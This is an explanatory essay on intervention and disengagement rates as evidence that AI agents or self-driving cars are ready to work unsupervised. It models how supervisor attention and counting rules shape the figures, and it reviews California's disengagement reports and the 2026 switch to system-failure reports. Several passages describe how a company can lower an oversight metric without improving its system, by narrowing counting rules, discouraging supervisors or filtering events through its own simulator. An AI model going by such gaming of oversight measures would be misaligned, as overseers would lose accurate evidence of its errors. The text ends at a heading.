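# Intervention and handover rates as measures of whether an AI agent is ready to work unsupervised

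## What an intervention rate measures and what readiness requires

An intervention rate is the number of times people step in to stop, correct or take over from an AI system, divided by the amount of work the system does in that period. The measure is best known from self-driving cars, because California for years required companies to file annual counts of a closely related event. It has since spread to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of methods for evaluating such programs, lists the human intervention rate as a safety metric, along with the rate of policy violations and the severity of harm.

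Developers, regulators and buyers use the intervention rate to decide whether a system can work without supervision. A low rate sometimes justifies removing the human supervisor, but the rate may be equally low whether the system rarely goes wrong or the supervisor rarely notices when it does.

### The terms

An *intervention* is any act by which a human stops, corrects, overrides or takes over from an AI system while it works. If an AI agent answers a small hotel's email and a receptionist checks the replies, she intervenes when she rewrites one that quotes the wrong price. A *handover* is a transfer of a task, or of one decision in it, from the system to a human, at the system's request or under a rule. The agent hands over when it forwards her a demand for a £300 refund because the owner lets only staff decide on refunds. Interventions and handovers should be counted separately, since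 an agent that forwards half its email may need very few corrections in the other half.

*Exposure* is the amount of work over which someone counts interventions. For the hotel, it might be the 600 emails of one week. For other systems, it is miles, hours, tasks, turns of a conversation or tool calls (single uses of outside software). The *counting rule* defines which events count as interventions, for example whether the receptionist's correction of a comma does. The *reporting threshold* is the level of seriousness below which nobody has to disclose a counted event. The receptionist might log every correction but tell the owner only about those that prevented mistakes that would have lost the hotel a booking.

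*Readiness* is evidence that a system, in a stated range of conditions, would do acceptably little harm and enough useful work without the supervising human. The hotel would need evidence that if the receptionist went home at six and left the agent to handle booking enquiries in English overnight, it would make few double bookings and answer most guests. The definition includes useful work because an agent could avoid double bookings by not answering any enquiries.

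In road testing, a *disengagement* happens when the system or the test driver switches off a car's self-driving mode. California's official definition, which *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) quotes, covers cases where the technology fails or where safe operation requires the driver to take immediate manual control. As worded, it does not cover a driver who takes the wheel to park for lunch.

The choice of exposure (tasks or steps, for example) can change the figure as much as the counting rule does. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) defines the human intervention rate as how often a supervisor must step in, by manual approval, correction or rollback (undoing what the agent did), and gives formulas for a rate per task and a rate per step. Suppose an agent does 100 tasks of 50 steps each, and a supervisor steps in three times in each of 20 tasks. The supervisor stepped in on 20% of tasks, or at 1.2%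 of steps. Both figures are correct, but a seller has an incentive to report the smaller one.

A third variant, from the chemistry-agent survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), divides the number of mandatory human gates in a workflow by the number of consequential decisions in it. This ratio describes the workflow's design. It is the same whether the people at the gates approve every proposal or reject half of them, so it can't be compared with a rate of actual corrections.

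### The case for the measure

An intervention rate is easy to collect because the test driver is already in the car, the receptionist is already reading the mail, and the software can log when either of them acts. It also seems to answer the buyer's question of whether to keep paying someone to watch, since a month without interventions suggests that nobody is needed. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to building structured arguments that a system is safe, concedes that requiring a disengagement rate in proportion to human drivers' crash rate looks feasible at first glance, and gives 76 disengagements per million miles as the best Californian figure for 2019.

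The third and most serious attraction is statistical. Interventions happen far more often than disasters, so it takes much less data to estimate their rate.

If bad events occur at a true rate of r per unit of work, the chance of a system completing N units without one is roughly e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. A clean record over N units therefore gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/N. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures in that much testing would be at most 5%. For the hotel, a week of 600 emails without a serious error shows only that serious errors are probably rarer than one in 200. At 30,000 emails a year, that rate would still allow 150 serious errors.

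The numbers are much larger for cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than human drivers do. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

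That figure assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a fatality rate of this size to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years with the same fleet. Less severe events require less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that the cars match the human rates for those events.

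If a test driver intervenes once every 10,000 miles, a million miles yields about 100 interventions. By the same formula, the 95% margin is 1.96 divided by the square root of 100, or about ±20%. The 100-car fleet covers a million miles in 17 days, so a company can measure its intervention rate this precisely and repeat the measurement after the next software update, even though it would need over a decade to demonstrate anything about deaths.

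This is the strongest case for the measure, but it holds only if interventions track harm. If halving the interventions meant roughly halving the damage the system would do unsupervised, a precise intervention rate would be a quick and reliable proxy for that damage, which takes too long to measure directly. Otherwise, the ±20% applies only to the intervention rate, not to the damage.

Zhao and colleagues accept part of this case. They write that many disengagements are near misses, and that studying near misses is a powerful way to learn how far a system is from its target. In earlier work they fitted forecasting models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They still recommend such forecasts for planning road tests, but reject them for deciding whether a car is safe. The disengagement rate can fall over many updates even if some of those updates made the car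 worse, and safety today depends only on the latest version. If last week's update made the car worse, a forecast based on earlier data will not reflect the change until failures start to occur.

The 3/N bound has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the system and its surroundings stay the same throughout the test. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, concedes that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculation because a claim that fails even under the best possible conditions is overoptimistic. The post also objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it, when no developer would put a car on the road without other grounds for confidence. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine such grounds with road miles, which can reduce the mileage needed. The method helps only as far as the earlier evidence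 is sound.

### What goes into the observed rate

Whether interventions track harm depends on the person watching as well as on the system. A simple model separates the two:

R = n × d + p

R is the observed intervention rate, and n is the rate of moments that need an intervention. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of those moments in which the supervising human intervenes. The rate of *precautionary interventions*, which people make although the system would have coped without them, is p. A receptionist who rewrites a good reply because the guest is a regular adds to p. If the system sends a guest the wrong price and she doesn't catch it, that is a *missed intervention*, a moment that needed an intervention and got none. Missed interventions occur at a rate of n × (1 − d), and R does not include them.

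Here are two invented systems, with every rate per 1,000 tasks.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Moments that need an intervention (n) | 1 | 5 |
| Detection rate (d) | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| Precautionary interventions (p) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Observed intervention rate (R) | 4.9 | 1.25 |
| Missed interventions | 0.1 | 4.25 |

B goes wrong five times as often as A, and more than forty times as many of its errors get past the supervisor. B still looks almost four times readier on the published figure because its supervisor has more or less stopped looking, while A's careful supervisor steps in a lot, mostly without need.

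Real logs contain both kinds of distortion. Zhao and colleagues describe drivers who take over because they doubt that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern, or because the ride is uncomfortable. They also describe dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognises and that end harmlessly by luck. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports on an earlier analysis of Californian data up to 2019, in which disengagements triggered by the car became rarer while those triggered by the driver stayed frequent. The analysts attributed this to a lack of trust in the technology. If they were right, p made up a good part of the total. A count alone can't confirm this, because the log records a takeover the same way whether the driver was anxious or had good reason to intervene.

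R depends on three unknowns, so its value alone cannot determine them. An observed rate of 1.25 per 1,000 tasks is consistent with system B, with a flawless system and a nervous supervisor (n = 0, p = 1.25), and with a fairly good system and a perfect supervisor (n = 1.25, d = 1, p = 0).

Even comparing a system with its own past is unreliable, because d and p change over time. Zhao and colleagues argue that improving a car's driving software most likely makes the safety driver worse at stepping in, by weakening the driver's awareness of the situation or increasing their trust in the car. In an invented example, a system improves from n = 5 to n = 2, the supervisor relaxes from d = 0.9 to d = 0.45, and p stays at 0.5. The observed rate drops from 5.0 to 1.4, which makes the system look more than three times better when it is two and a half times better. Missed interventions rise from 0.5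 to 1.1, so the supervised operation has become more dangerous even though the observed rate improved. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that disengagements may also decline simply because drivers come to trust an unchanged vehicle.

The detection rate also depends on what the product lets people see and do. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review and intervention as inseparable, with review as the precondition for lasting human control. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) concludes from 695 documented incidents with deployed systems that the deployment configuration, rather than the model alone, determines what users can know, see, stop and undo when an agent fails. The same model can therefore have different detection rates in two products, so an intervention rate from one product is weak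 evidence about the other.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a way to measure d. Harmless but materially wrong proposals are inserted among those sent to human reviewers for approval, to see how many the reviewers catch, and the test actions are blocked before they have any effect. The paper also proposes recording how long reviewers take over each approval and what shares they edit and reject. Once d is known and p has been estimated by reviewing a sample of interventions, n is (R − p) / d. For system B that is (1.25 − 0.5) / 0.15, or 5, which is far less flattering than its R of 1.25.

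This correction depends on measuring d accurately. If planted errors are easier to spot than natural ones, the measured d will be too high and the calculated n too low. For example, measuring d as 0.3 instead of 0.15 would halve B's apparent error rate. Few measurements of detection rates have been published so far. The section on approval prompts covers those for a coding agent.

### From the rate to readiness

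Without the supervisor, d is zero, and unhandled errors per 1,000 tasks rise from 0.1 to 1 in system A and from 4.25 to 5 in system B. The supervisor is therefore useful in A and nearly useless in B. A manager who looked only at how much the supervisor contributes would cut the job at B first. The manager would be right that the job adds little, but wrong to treat B as ready to work unsupervised, because B is unsafe with or without its inattentive supervisor.

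So readiness depends on n and on how bad each of those moments would be if nobody acted. A count gives a misspelt name the same weight as a payment to the wrong account, though the two are not comparable. Kalra and Paddock mention the practice that comes closest to correcting this. After a test driver takes over, developers can work out what the car would have done without the intervention, and whether it would have crashed. This turns a count of takeovers into an estimate of prevented harm, but it doesn't cover the moments when nobody took over.

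Those can be hard to find even afterwards. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects over many steps, points out that an early mistake in understanding or planning may not cause a failure until the robot later makes contact with an object. The robot can look competent at every step while the risk builds up, so a supervisor watching for visible trouble has nothing to react to when the mistake is made. For this reason, Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety.

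A low rate may also result from the agent's design. Lassiter and Bent cite Feng and colleagues' argument that a designer can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability. At the highest of Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy, the user is an observer who can read the agent's activity logs but can't give it input or change its course. An agent built that way has an intervention rate of zero, however badly it works.

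A more direct test is to fix the amount of oversight in advance and see what happens on new cases. *READY or Not* (2026) describes such a test for business workflows. Evaluators first run the agent on representative tasks. They then use optimisation to find the cheapest oversight policy that meets the stated limits on reliability and risk. The policy is a rule for when the agent may act alone and when a human may step in. Finally, the evaluators freeze the policy and test it on cases that were not used to choose it.

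The agent and its human help pass or fail as a unit, so a pass does not show that the agent can work without the help. A pass is still enough for many buyers, who want to know how much staff time the system will take and what risk remains. Readiness to work unsupervised is a stronger claim, and it would need a pass under a policy with no supervising human.

### Lowering the rate without improving the system

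There are four ways to bring R down while the system stays exactly as it was.

One way to lower the rate is to narrow the counting rule. System A's rate falls from 4.9 to 0.9 if the company leaves out precautionary interventions. In principle this improves the measure, because precautionary interventions are noise. In practice, the company usually decides after the event which interventions were unnecessary, and it wants a low number. Every doubtful case it classifies as precautionary makes its product look better. Raising the reporting threshold also lowers the published figure, but leaves the internal log intact.

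Testing in easier conditions also lowers n for the reported work, without changing how the car would perform elsewhere. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that driving mainly on highways with controlled access is likely to produce fewer disengagements than driving on crowded city streets, and that tests of a finished system are likely to give a different rate from tests of a newly built component. Outsiders can correct for easier conditions only if they know where and when the testing took place. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) states that California's reports often lacked these details, which made it impossible to compare one company's safety with another's or with that of human drivers.

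A company can discourage the human from intervening by asking for a written explanation of every stop, paying a bonus for uninterrupted runs, or sending one reviewer so many approval prompts (an agent's requests for permission to act) that clicking "yes" becomes a reflex. Both d and p then fall, and each drop lowers R. If system A's supervisor goes from d = 0.9 and p = 4 to d = 0.5 and p = 1, the observed rate drops from 4.9 to 1.5 and missed interventions become five times as frequent. This can happen unintentionally when staff are busy. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* concludes that when human approvals are a formality, the agent's real level of autonomy is higher than its configuration or the company's policy states.

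People's help can also shift to work that the intervention rate doesn't count. *READY or Not* lists review, approval, clarification, correction, retry, escalation and takeover as forms of intervention, some during the work and others after it is complete. A count of takeovers alone omits the rest. The hotel could tell its receptionist to stop correcting the agent's replies and hire an evening clerk to ring guests and repair the bookings. The agent's intervention rate would then fall to zero while the hotel spent more on wages.

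Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that treating a self-driving car's disengagements per mile as a sign of safety gives companies an incentive to improve that figure instead of safety.

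## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2025

From 2014 until it changed the rule in 2026, California required every company with a permit to test self-driving cars on public roads to report its disengagements once a year. Journalists and campaigners used the figures to rank the companies by readiness. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which collected and published the reports, warned against this more than once. When it released that year's 48 reports in 2019, it said they "are not intended to compare one company with another" (California DMV, 2019).

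### What companies had to report

The rule was section 227.50 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. Its definition of disengagement, quoted earlier, covers detected failures of the technology and takeovers required for safe operation. For cars with nobody at the wheel, the second part covered any deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

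Both parts depend on the company's judgement. The company writes the software that detects failures, so it sets how sensitive the detection is. Someone at the company must also decide afterwards whether safe operation "required" a takeover. If a cyclist wobbles and the test driver brakes, the answer depends on what the car would have done if the driver hadn't braked, which nobody observed.

The DMV chose this wording on purpose. Waymo (2016), in its filing for that year, quotes the department's explanation that companies should not be "reporting each common or routine disengagement". This was reasonable because Waymo's cars switched in and out of self-driving mode many times a day. But the definition left each company to decide where the threshold for reporting lay. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its driverless-testing rules records that the AAA motoring clubs asked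 for more direction, so that the reports would become more specific and consistent.

The California DMV's reporting form, *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2020), had one row for each disengagement. The company entered the date, the vehicle, the type of road, whether a driver was present, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger started the disengagement. It also had to describe the cause in terms a non-technical person could follow. A second table listed each car's monthly miles.

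The form has no column for how serious each disengagement was, and it doesn't split the miles by type of road. Waymo's 2016 filing lists 112 of its 124 disengagements on streets and 12 on highways, but readers can't calculate separate rates without the miles driven on each.

The reports left out a lot of driving. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), they excluded driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation, and under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. So when a company moved its most dependable cars from testing into service, their miles no longer counted toward its disengagement rate.

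### Nine companies in 2016

Harris added up the reports for 2016 in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* and found 2,578 disengagements at nine companies, or about one every three hours. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, gives the counts behind that total. The last column is miles divided by disengagements.

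| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| BMW | 638 | 1 | 638 |
| Ford | 590 | 3 | 197 |
| Nissan | 4,099 | 28 | 146 |
| Cruise | 10,015 | 284 | 35 |
| Delphi | 3,125 | 178 | 18 |
| Tesla | 550 | 182 | 3 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 673 | 336 | 2 |
| Bosch | 981 | 1,442 | 0.7 |

Bosch drove 0.15% of the miles and reported 56% of the disengagements. The "one every three hours" figure therefore largely reflects three Bosch cars and how Bosch counted. On these figures, Waymo's rate is about 7,500 times lower than Bosch's, but Harris warns that Waymo's cars were not thousands of times safer, because every company counted disengagements differently.

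In its filing, Waymo puts its disengagements from all causes at "many thousands" a year, most of them routine. At 5,000 a year, its unfiltered rate would have been one per 127 miles, slightly worse than the rate Nissan reported, though nobody outside Nissan knows how heavily Nissan filtered its own count.

Some of the other rates are based on too little driving to be meaningful. Ford's is based on three disengagements and BMW's on one. Harris found that almost all of Tesla's 182 disengagements happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly while the company was filming a promotional video. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor Harris interviewed, suspected that the carmakers with few miles and many disengagements were occasionally using a local car to collect data for a specific project. A high rate from such a project could mean only that the engineers were testing a part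 of the system that didn't work yet.

### Waymo's replays

Waymo reported 124 of its many thousands of disengagements, and its filing explains how it chose them. Test drivers were told to take over whenever they had any doubt, and even to make the ride more comfortable. The car saved a record of the circumstances each time. Engineers then replayed the event without the takeover in a simulator that Waymo had built. The simulator predicted what the car would have done and where the pedestrians, cyclists and other cars would have gone. It could also generate thousands of variations in which the vehicles moved at slightly different times, speeds and angles. According to Harris, Waymo reported a takeover only if the car would otherwise have done something unsafe.

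There is a good case for replay, which is meant to remove the precautionary interventions (p in the model R = n × d + p) after the fact. Test drivers can then take over whenever they feel uneasy without worsening the company's figures, so the company has less reason to discourage them from doing so.

Replay can also grade the remaining takeovers. The blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* lists the cases replay can distinguish: a nervous driver without a real problem, a tricky situation caused by someone else, a car that was stuck but safe, a mistake without danger, a dangerous mistake that would have ended harmlessly, and a collision of a stated severity. The rule grouped these cases together or left them out.

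For 2016, Waymo calculated that nine of its disengagements would have ended with the car hitting something if the driver had done nothing, or one contact per 71,000 miles. The same blog post puts human drivers at very roughly one minor bump per 100,000 miles. These two rates can be compared because they count similar events, unlike a raw count of takeovers. But with only nine events, the margin is about ±65%, too wide to settle which was better.

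The weakness of this method is that Waymo relies on its own simulator to decide which takeovers to report. Suppose that Waymo replayed 5,000 takeovers, reported 124 and discarded the rest. If the simulator wrongly cleared just one in 40 of the discarded ones, the true number would be about twice the reported one. This could happen in at least two ways. A driver may take over because the car hasn't noticed a pedestrian, and if the pedestrian is also missing from the saved record, the simulation will show no collision. The simulation also relies on a guess about how a real cyclist would respond to a car behaving oddly. Outsiders can't check for these errors, because the filing describes only the disengagements that Waymo chose to report. They would need the total number of takeovers, the share that Waymo discarded, and a sample of the discarded ones.

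Replay is also of little use for studying the first half of the definition, in which the car itself alerts the driver to take over. Test drivers took control an average of 0.9 seconds after such an alert. Walker Smith asked whether the car could have reached a safe state by itself, say by pulling over, instead of disengaging at once. For a car without a driver, this matters far more than a test driver's reaction time.

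The distinction also changes how Waymo's progress looks. Its total rate fell by 75% between the 2015 and 2016 reports, from 0.80 to 0.20 disengagements per thousand miles. About 95% of that improvement came from disengagements after the car detected a failure in itself, such as a broken wire between the main and backup systems, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07. Disengagements in which safe operation required the driver fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. There were roughly 70 of these in the first period and 80 in the second, over more miles, which is too few to rule out chance as the reason for the lower rate. The filing is good evidence that Waymo's equipment or its self-checks had improved, but weak evidence that the cars were driving better.

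### Apple's "important" disengagements

Apple changed what it counted partway through its first report, which covered April 2017 to November 2018. According to AppleInsider's description of the covering letter, dated 21 December 2018, Apple disclosed every disengagement up to June 2018: 40,198 manual takeovers and 36,359 disengagements that the software started, in 24,604 miles. From July it disclosed only "important disengagements", meaning those that might have led to a safety-related event or a breach of the rules of the road. There were 28 in 56,135 miles. *Self-Driving Test Miles Zoom In California* (Bigelow, 2019) gives the same counts and quotes the same definition from the filing.

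Apple's cars disengaged about three times per mile under the first rule and once per 2,005 miles under the second, a rate some 6,200 times lower. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) compares the second figure with the one disengagement per 1.1 miles that had put Apple at the bottom of the rankings. But the 1.1-mile figure combines events counted under both rules, so it doesn't describe the cars under either.

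The cars may also have improved in July 2018. Apple could have shown whether they had by counting the important disengagements among the earlier 76,557, or by continuing to publish the full count next to the new one. At the old rate, the cars would have had about 175,000 disengagements of all kinds in the second period, but Apple published only the 28 it counted as important.

The letter calls the earlier reporting "over-inclusive", which is a fair reason for the change, since a list of 76,557 events, many of them software warnings, is not much use to a regulator. But the new threshold is a problem because it may also exclude planned takeovers. Apple's policy was that drivers should take over before construction zones, approaching emergency vehicles and unexpected objects in the road, because the cars couldn't handle them yet. A driver who takes over well before a construction zone prevents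 any danger, so the event may never count as important. Without a driver, the car would be stuck or in trouble at every construction zone. VentureBeat reports that another developer, Aurora, kept a separate internal count of these planned takeovers, which it called "policy" disengagements. They are among the most useful events to count when judging readiness, since each one marks a job that the car cannot do alone.

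The change also made later figures harder to interpret. Claims Journal reports that Apple averaged about 118 miles per disengagement in 2019. That is roughly a hundredfold improvement on the one mile reported for the year before, but a seventeenfold decline from the 2,005 miles of late 2018, and Apple had written in its letter that it expected future reports to focus on important disengagements. The decline may mean that the cars got worse, that they moved to harder roads, or that the threshold shifted again. The rise to 145 miles in 2020, which Fortune (2021) took as a sign of better technology, could easily be chance, since there were only 64 disengagements in 2019 and 130 in 2020.

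### Cruise in 2019

Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, went from one disengagement per 1,236 miles in the 2017 report to one per 5,205 in 2018. For 2019, it reported each half of the year separately. VentureBeat gives 43 disengagements in 328,285 miles for the first half (one per 7,635 miles) and 25 in 502,755 miles for the second (one per 20,110). Cruise attributed the improvement to upgrades and revamped testing procedures.

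This is too big a change to be luck. Even with so few events, a 95% range for the improvement runs from about 1.6 times to 4.3 times. But nobody outside Cruise can tell how much of it was the car. Per 100,000 miles, the rate fell from 13.1 to 5.0, and each of these invented accounts reproduces that fall exactly:

| What changed | First half | Second half | Missed interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
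| The car improved | n = 12, d = 0.9, p = 2.3 | n = 3, d = 0.9, p = 2.3 | 1.2, then 0.3 |
| Drivers made fewer needless takeovers | n = 5, d = 0.9, p = 8.6 | n = 5, d = 0.9, p = 0.5 | 0.5, then 0.5 |
| Drivers caught fewer problems | n = 12, d = 0.9, p = 2.3 | n = 12, d = 0.225, p = 2.3 | 1.2, then 9.3 |

In the first account the car has become four times better, in the second it hasn't changed, and in the third the testing has become much more dangerous. A stricter view of which disengagements were reportable would also fit the figures. Nothing suggests that the third account is what happened at Cruise, and the company did disclose that its procedures had changed, which nobody could have learned from the annual rate alone. But the disclosure didn't measure how much the change affected the rate. To measure that, Cruise would have had to run the new software under the old procedures for a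 while, or the old software under the new ones.

The test would have required many miles of driving. At one disengagement per 7,635 miles, 100,000 miles of overlap would yield only about 13 disengagements. Still, Cruise drove more than 830,000 miles in California that year.

### Whether disengagements track crashes

A disengagement rate would still be useful if companies with fewer disengagements also had fewer crashes. California also collected collision reports, so in principle a researcher can compare the two. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) examines the trends and triggers of disengagements, and Wang and Li (2019) built statistical models of how crashes with automated vehicles happen. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, a later study of disengagements and mileage, cites both.

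Disengagements are hard to link to crashes because a takeover that prevents a crash is still recorded as a disengagement. More alert test drivers therefore mean more disengagements and fewer crashes, while a worse car probably means more of both. A correlation across companies mixes these effects, so even its sign may be weak evidence about the cars. The correlation also covers only supervised driving, but the question is what would happen without supervision.

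Crashes are a poor measure too. Harris notes that none of the 2016 disengagements led to an accident. The law firm Fenwick (2020) counted 24 collision reports in the first part of 2020 and found that in nearly all of them someone had driven into the back of the self-driving car. Few test drivers could have prevented those collisions by taking over.

Waymo's replays provide a rough test that avoids some of these problems, because they estimate what the car would have hit if nobody had intervened. Waymo counted 13 such contacts in the 2015 report and nine in the 2016 report, which covered 50% more miles. The contact rate therefore fell by a little over half, while the disengagement rate fell by three quarters, so anyone who used disengagements as a proxy for harm would have overestimated the improvement. The counts are too small to support that conclusion with any confidence, and the simulator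 is Waymo's own, but the results give no support to the assumption that the two rates fall at the same pace.

### The companies' objections

By early 2020 most of the leading companies had turned against the reports. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, wrote that the idea of disengagements as a meaningful signal of readiness for commercial deployment "is a myth", as Claims Journal reports. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, asked whether 100 million miles in a flat, dry area with few intersections and no other vehicles or people were comparable to 100 miles in busy Pittsburgh. He also pointed out that test drivers may hesitate to switch the system on in a difficult spot if they know that someone is watching the rate. This lowers the count because the system is then tested on easier driving.

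Fenwick adds that the rule penalized useful testing. A company that tested its newest software on difficult streets would look less ready than a competitor on empty roads, even if the harder tests produced the better car. The firm also found many of the descriptions of causes nearly useless. The most common label, "Perception discrepancy", could cover anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction, and Toyota's research institute described nearly all of its disengagements as "Safety Driver proactive disengagement".

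These objections are mostly right, but the companies have not held them consistently. In February 2019, after its rate had halved to one disengagement per 11,017 miles, Waymo (2019) wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later it said that the metric gave no relevant insight into its system's capabilities. Its rate had improved again, to one per 13,219 miles, but Baidu had reported a lower rate of six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one per 18,050, compared with one per 205 the year before. Cruise moved in the opposite direction, announcing an average of "only one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles" for 2020 a year after Vogt's post, according to The Robot Report.

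Defenders of the reports argued that the public had no alternative. Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Arizona and Florida had become centres of testing partly because they required no such disclosure. Consumer Watchdog argued in 2017 that without the reports the public could not find out what happened "when companies use public roads as their laboratories". Bigelow thought the reports were useful for following one company from year to year, though the examples of Apple and Cruise show that those comparisons can easily mislead too.

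The reporting form was standard, but each company was left to determine what counted as a disengagement, as The Robot Report noted in its coverage of the 2023 figures. The DMV did enforce the duty to file, and suspended the permits of at least two companies that sent in no report.

Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer quoted by Claims Journal, gave the best answer to the companies. He accepted some of their objections but called others disingenuous, because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement. The rule required a plain description of the causes, and the form allowed attachments, so any company that thought the public lacked context could have supplied it. It's hard to sympathize much with a company that repeatedly writes "proactive disengagement" and then complains that outsiders can't interpret the number. Pony.ai, by Fenwick's account, did describe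 each of its disengagements in detail.

The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 and found that the human driver had started 86% of disengagements on average, in some cases out of caution. The rate in those years therefore depended mainly on test drivers' decisions.

### The last full year

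Between December 2024 and November 2025, companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in California, according to the DMV. The total had been 4,498,066 miles the year before, and over 9 million the year before that. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives rates for three of the leading companies, which it compiled from the DMV's data:

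| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These three account for about 4.7 million miles, or roughly half of the DMV's total.

Zoox's rate is about three times better than Waymo's. The gap is too wide to be chance, even with a margin of error of about ±44% on Zoox's 20 events, but it doesn't show that Zoox was more ready than Waymo. Waymo was already running a commercial driverless service in California, and the reports exclude all driving under its deployment permit. They count only the driving that Waymo still classed as testing, which may have involved newer software or harder places than its daily service.

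Nuro's figure got worse, from one disengagement per 2,044 miles in the previous report to one per 646. Consumer Watchdog treated this as a reason to keep Nuro's technology out of Uber's planned robotaxis. That may be right, and with 244 disengagements the decline is certainly real. But Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a company testing new software on a new vehicle should expect more takeovers at first. A reader would need to know which vehicle and software version each disengagement came from, and how many miles each combination had driven, to tell a worse system from an unfinished one. The form identifies the vehicle and gives its monthly mileage, but it has no field for the software version.

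## California's 2026 change from disengagements to system failures

California no longer requires disengagement reports. The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) covered mainly because they open the state's roads to driverless lorries. The same rules replace the annual count of disengagements with several smaller counts, which depend on the company's permit:

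| What companies report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led to a takeover | Monthly | Not required | Quarterly, Level 3 only |
| Immobilisations (stuck cars) | Not required | Monthly | Quarterly, Levels 4 and 5 |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles in self-driving mode | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |

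SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the levels. A Level 3 car drives itself but needs a person in the driver's seat who can take over, while Level 4 and 5 cars don't need that person.

The monthly duties start 120 days after the rules take effect. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, some provisions took effect immediately and others later. If the 120 days ran from the day of adoption, they ended on 26 August 2026, and the first system-failure reports covering a full month, September, are due on 15 October.

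The new rules don't require companies to report disengagements alongside system failures, even for a few months, so outsiders can't work out how the old figures relate to the new ones. The same problem arose when Apple changed its counting rule in 2018.

### What counts as a system failure

The full name of the new event is *dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure*. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, recognising what is on the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the self-driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of this task "on a sustained basis". The definition includes cases where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited".

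For a car with a test driver, a takeover is reportable if it meets three conditions:

1. Something in the car malfunctioned, or the system's performance was degraded.
2. The problem kept the system from driving reliably.
3. The test driver took over because of it.

The California DMV explains in its final statement of reasons that companies must report a system failure only when the test driver takes over, although one sentence in the rule, read alone, would require them to report every failure. If a camera fogs up for two minutes and the driver doesn't notice, the company has nothing to report. The new count therefore still depends on the detection rate, as the old one did.

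The rule does require companies to report system failures "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how the event would have ended. A company can no longer leave out a system failure because its simulator predicted a harmless ending, as Waymo could with its replays. It can presumably still use a replay to decide that there was no failure.

Each report gives the date, the time, the coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres) and the cause, in language a non-technical person can follow. The old form recorded only the type of road for location, but outsiders can now see whether a company's failures cluster at one junction. The rule doesn't require reports to include the severity of the event or the software version, so a reader still couldn't tell whether a figure like Nuro's for 2025 came from a worse system or an unfinished one. The DMV can ask for the software version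 when it investigates an incident.

### The DMV's reasons

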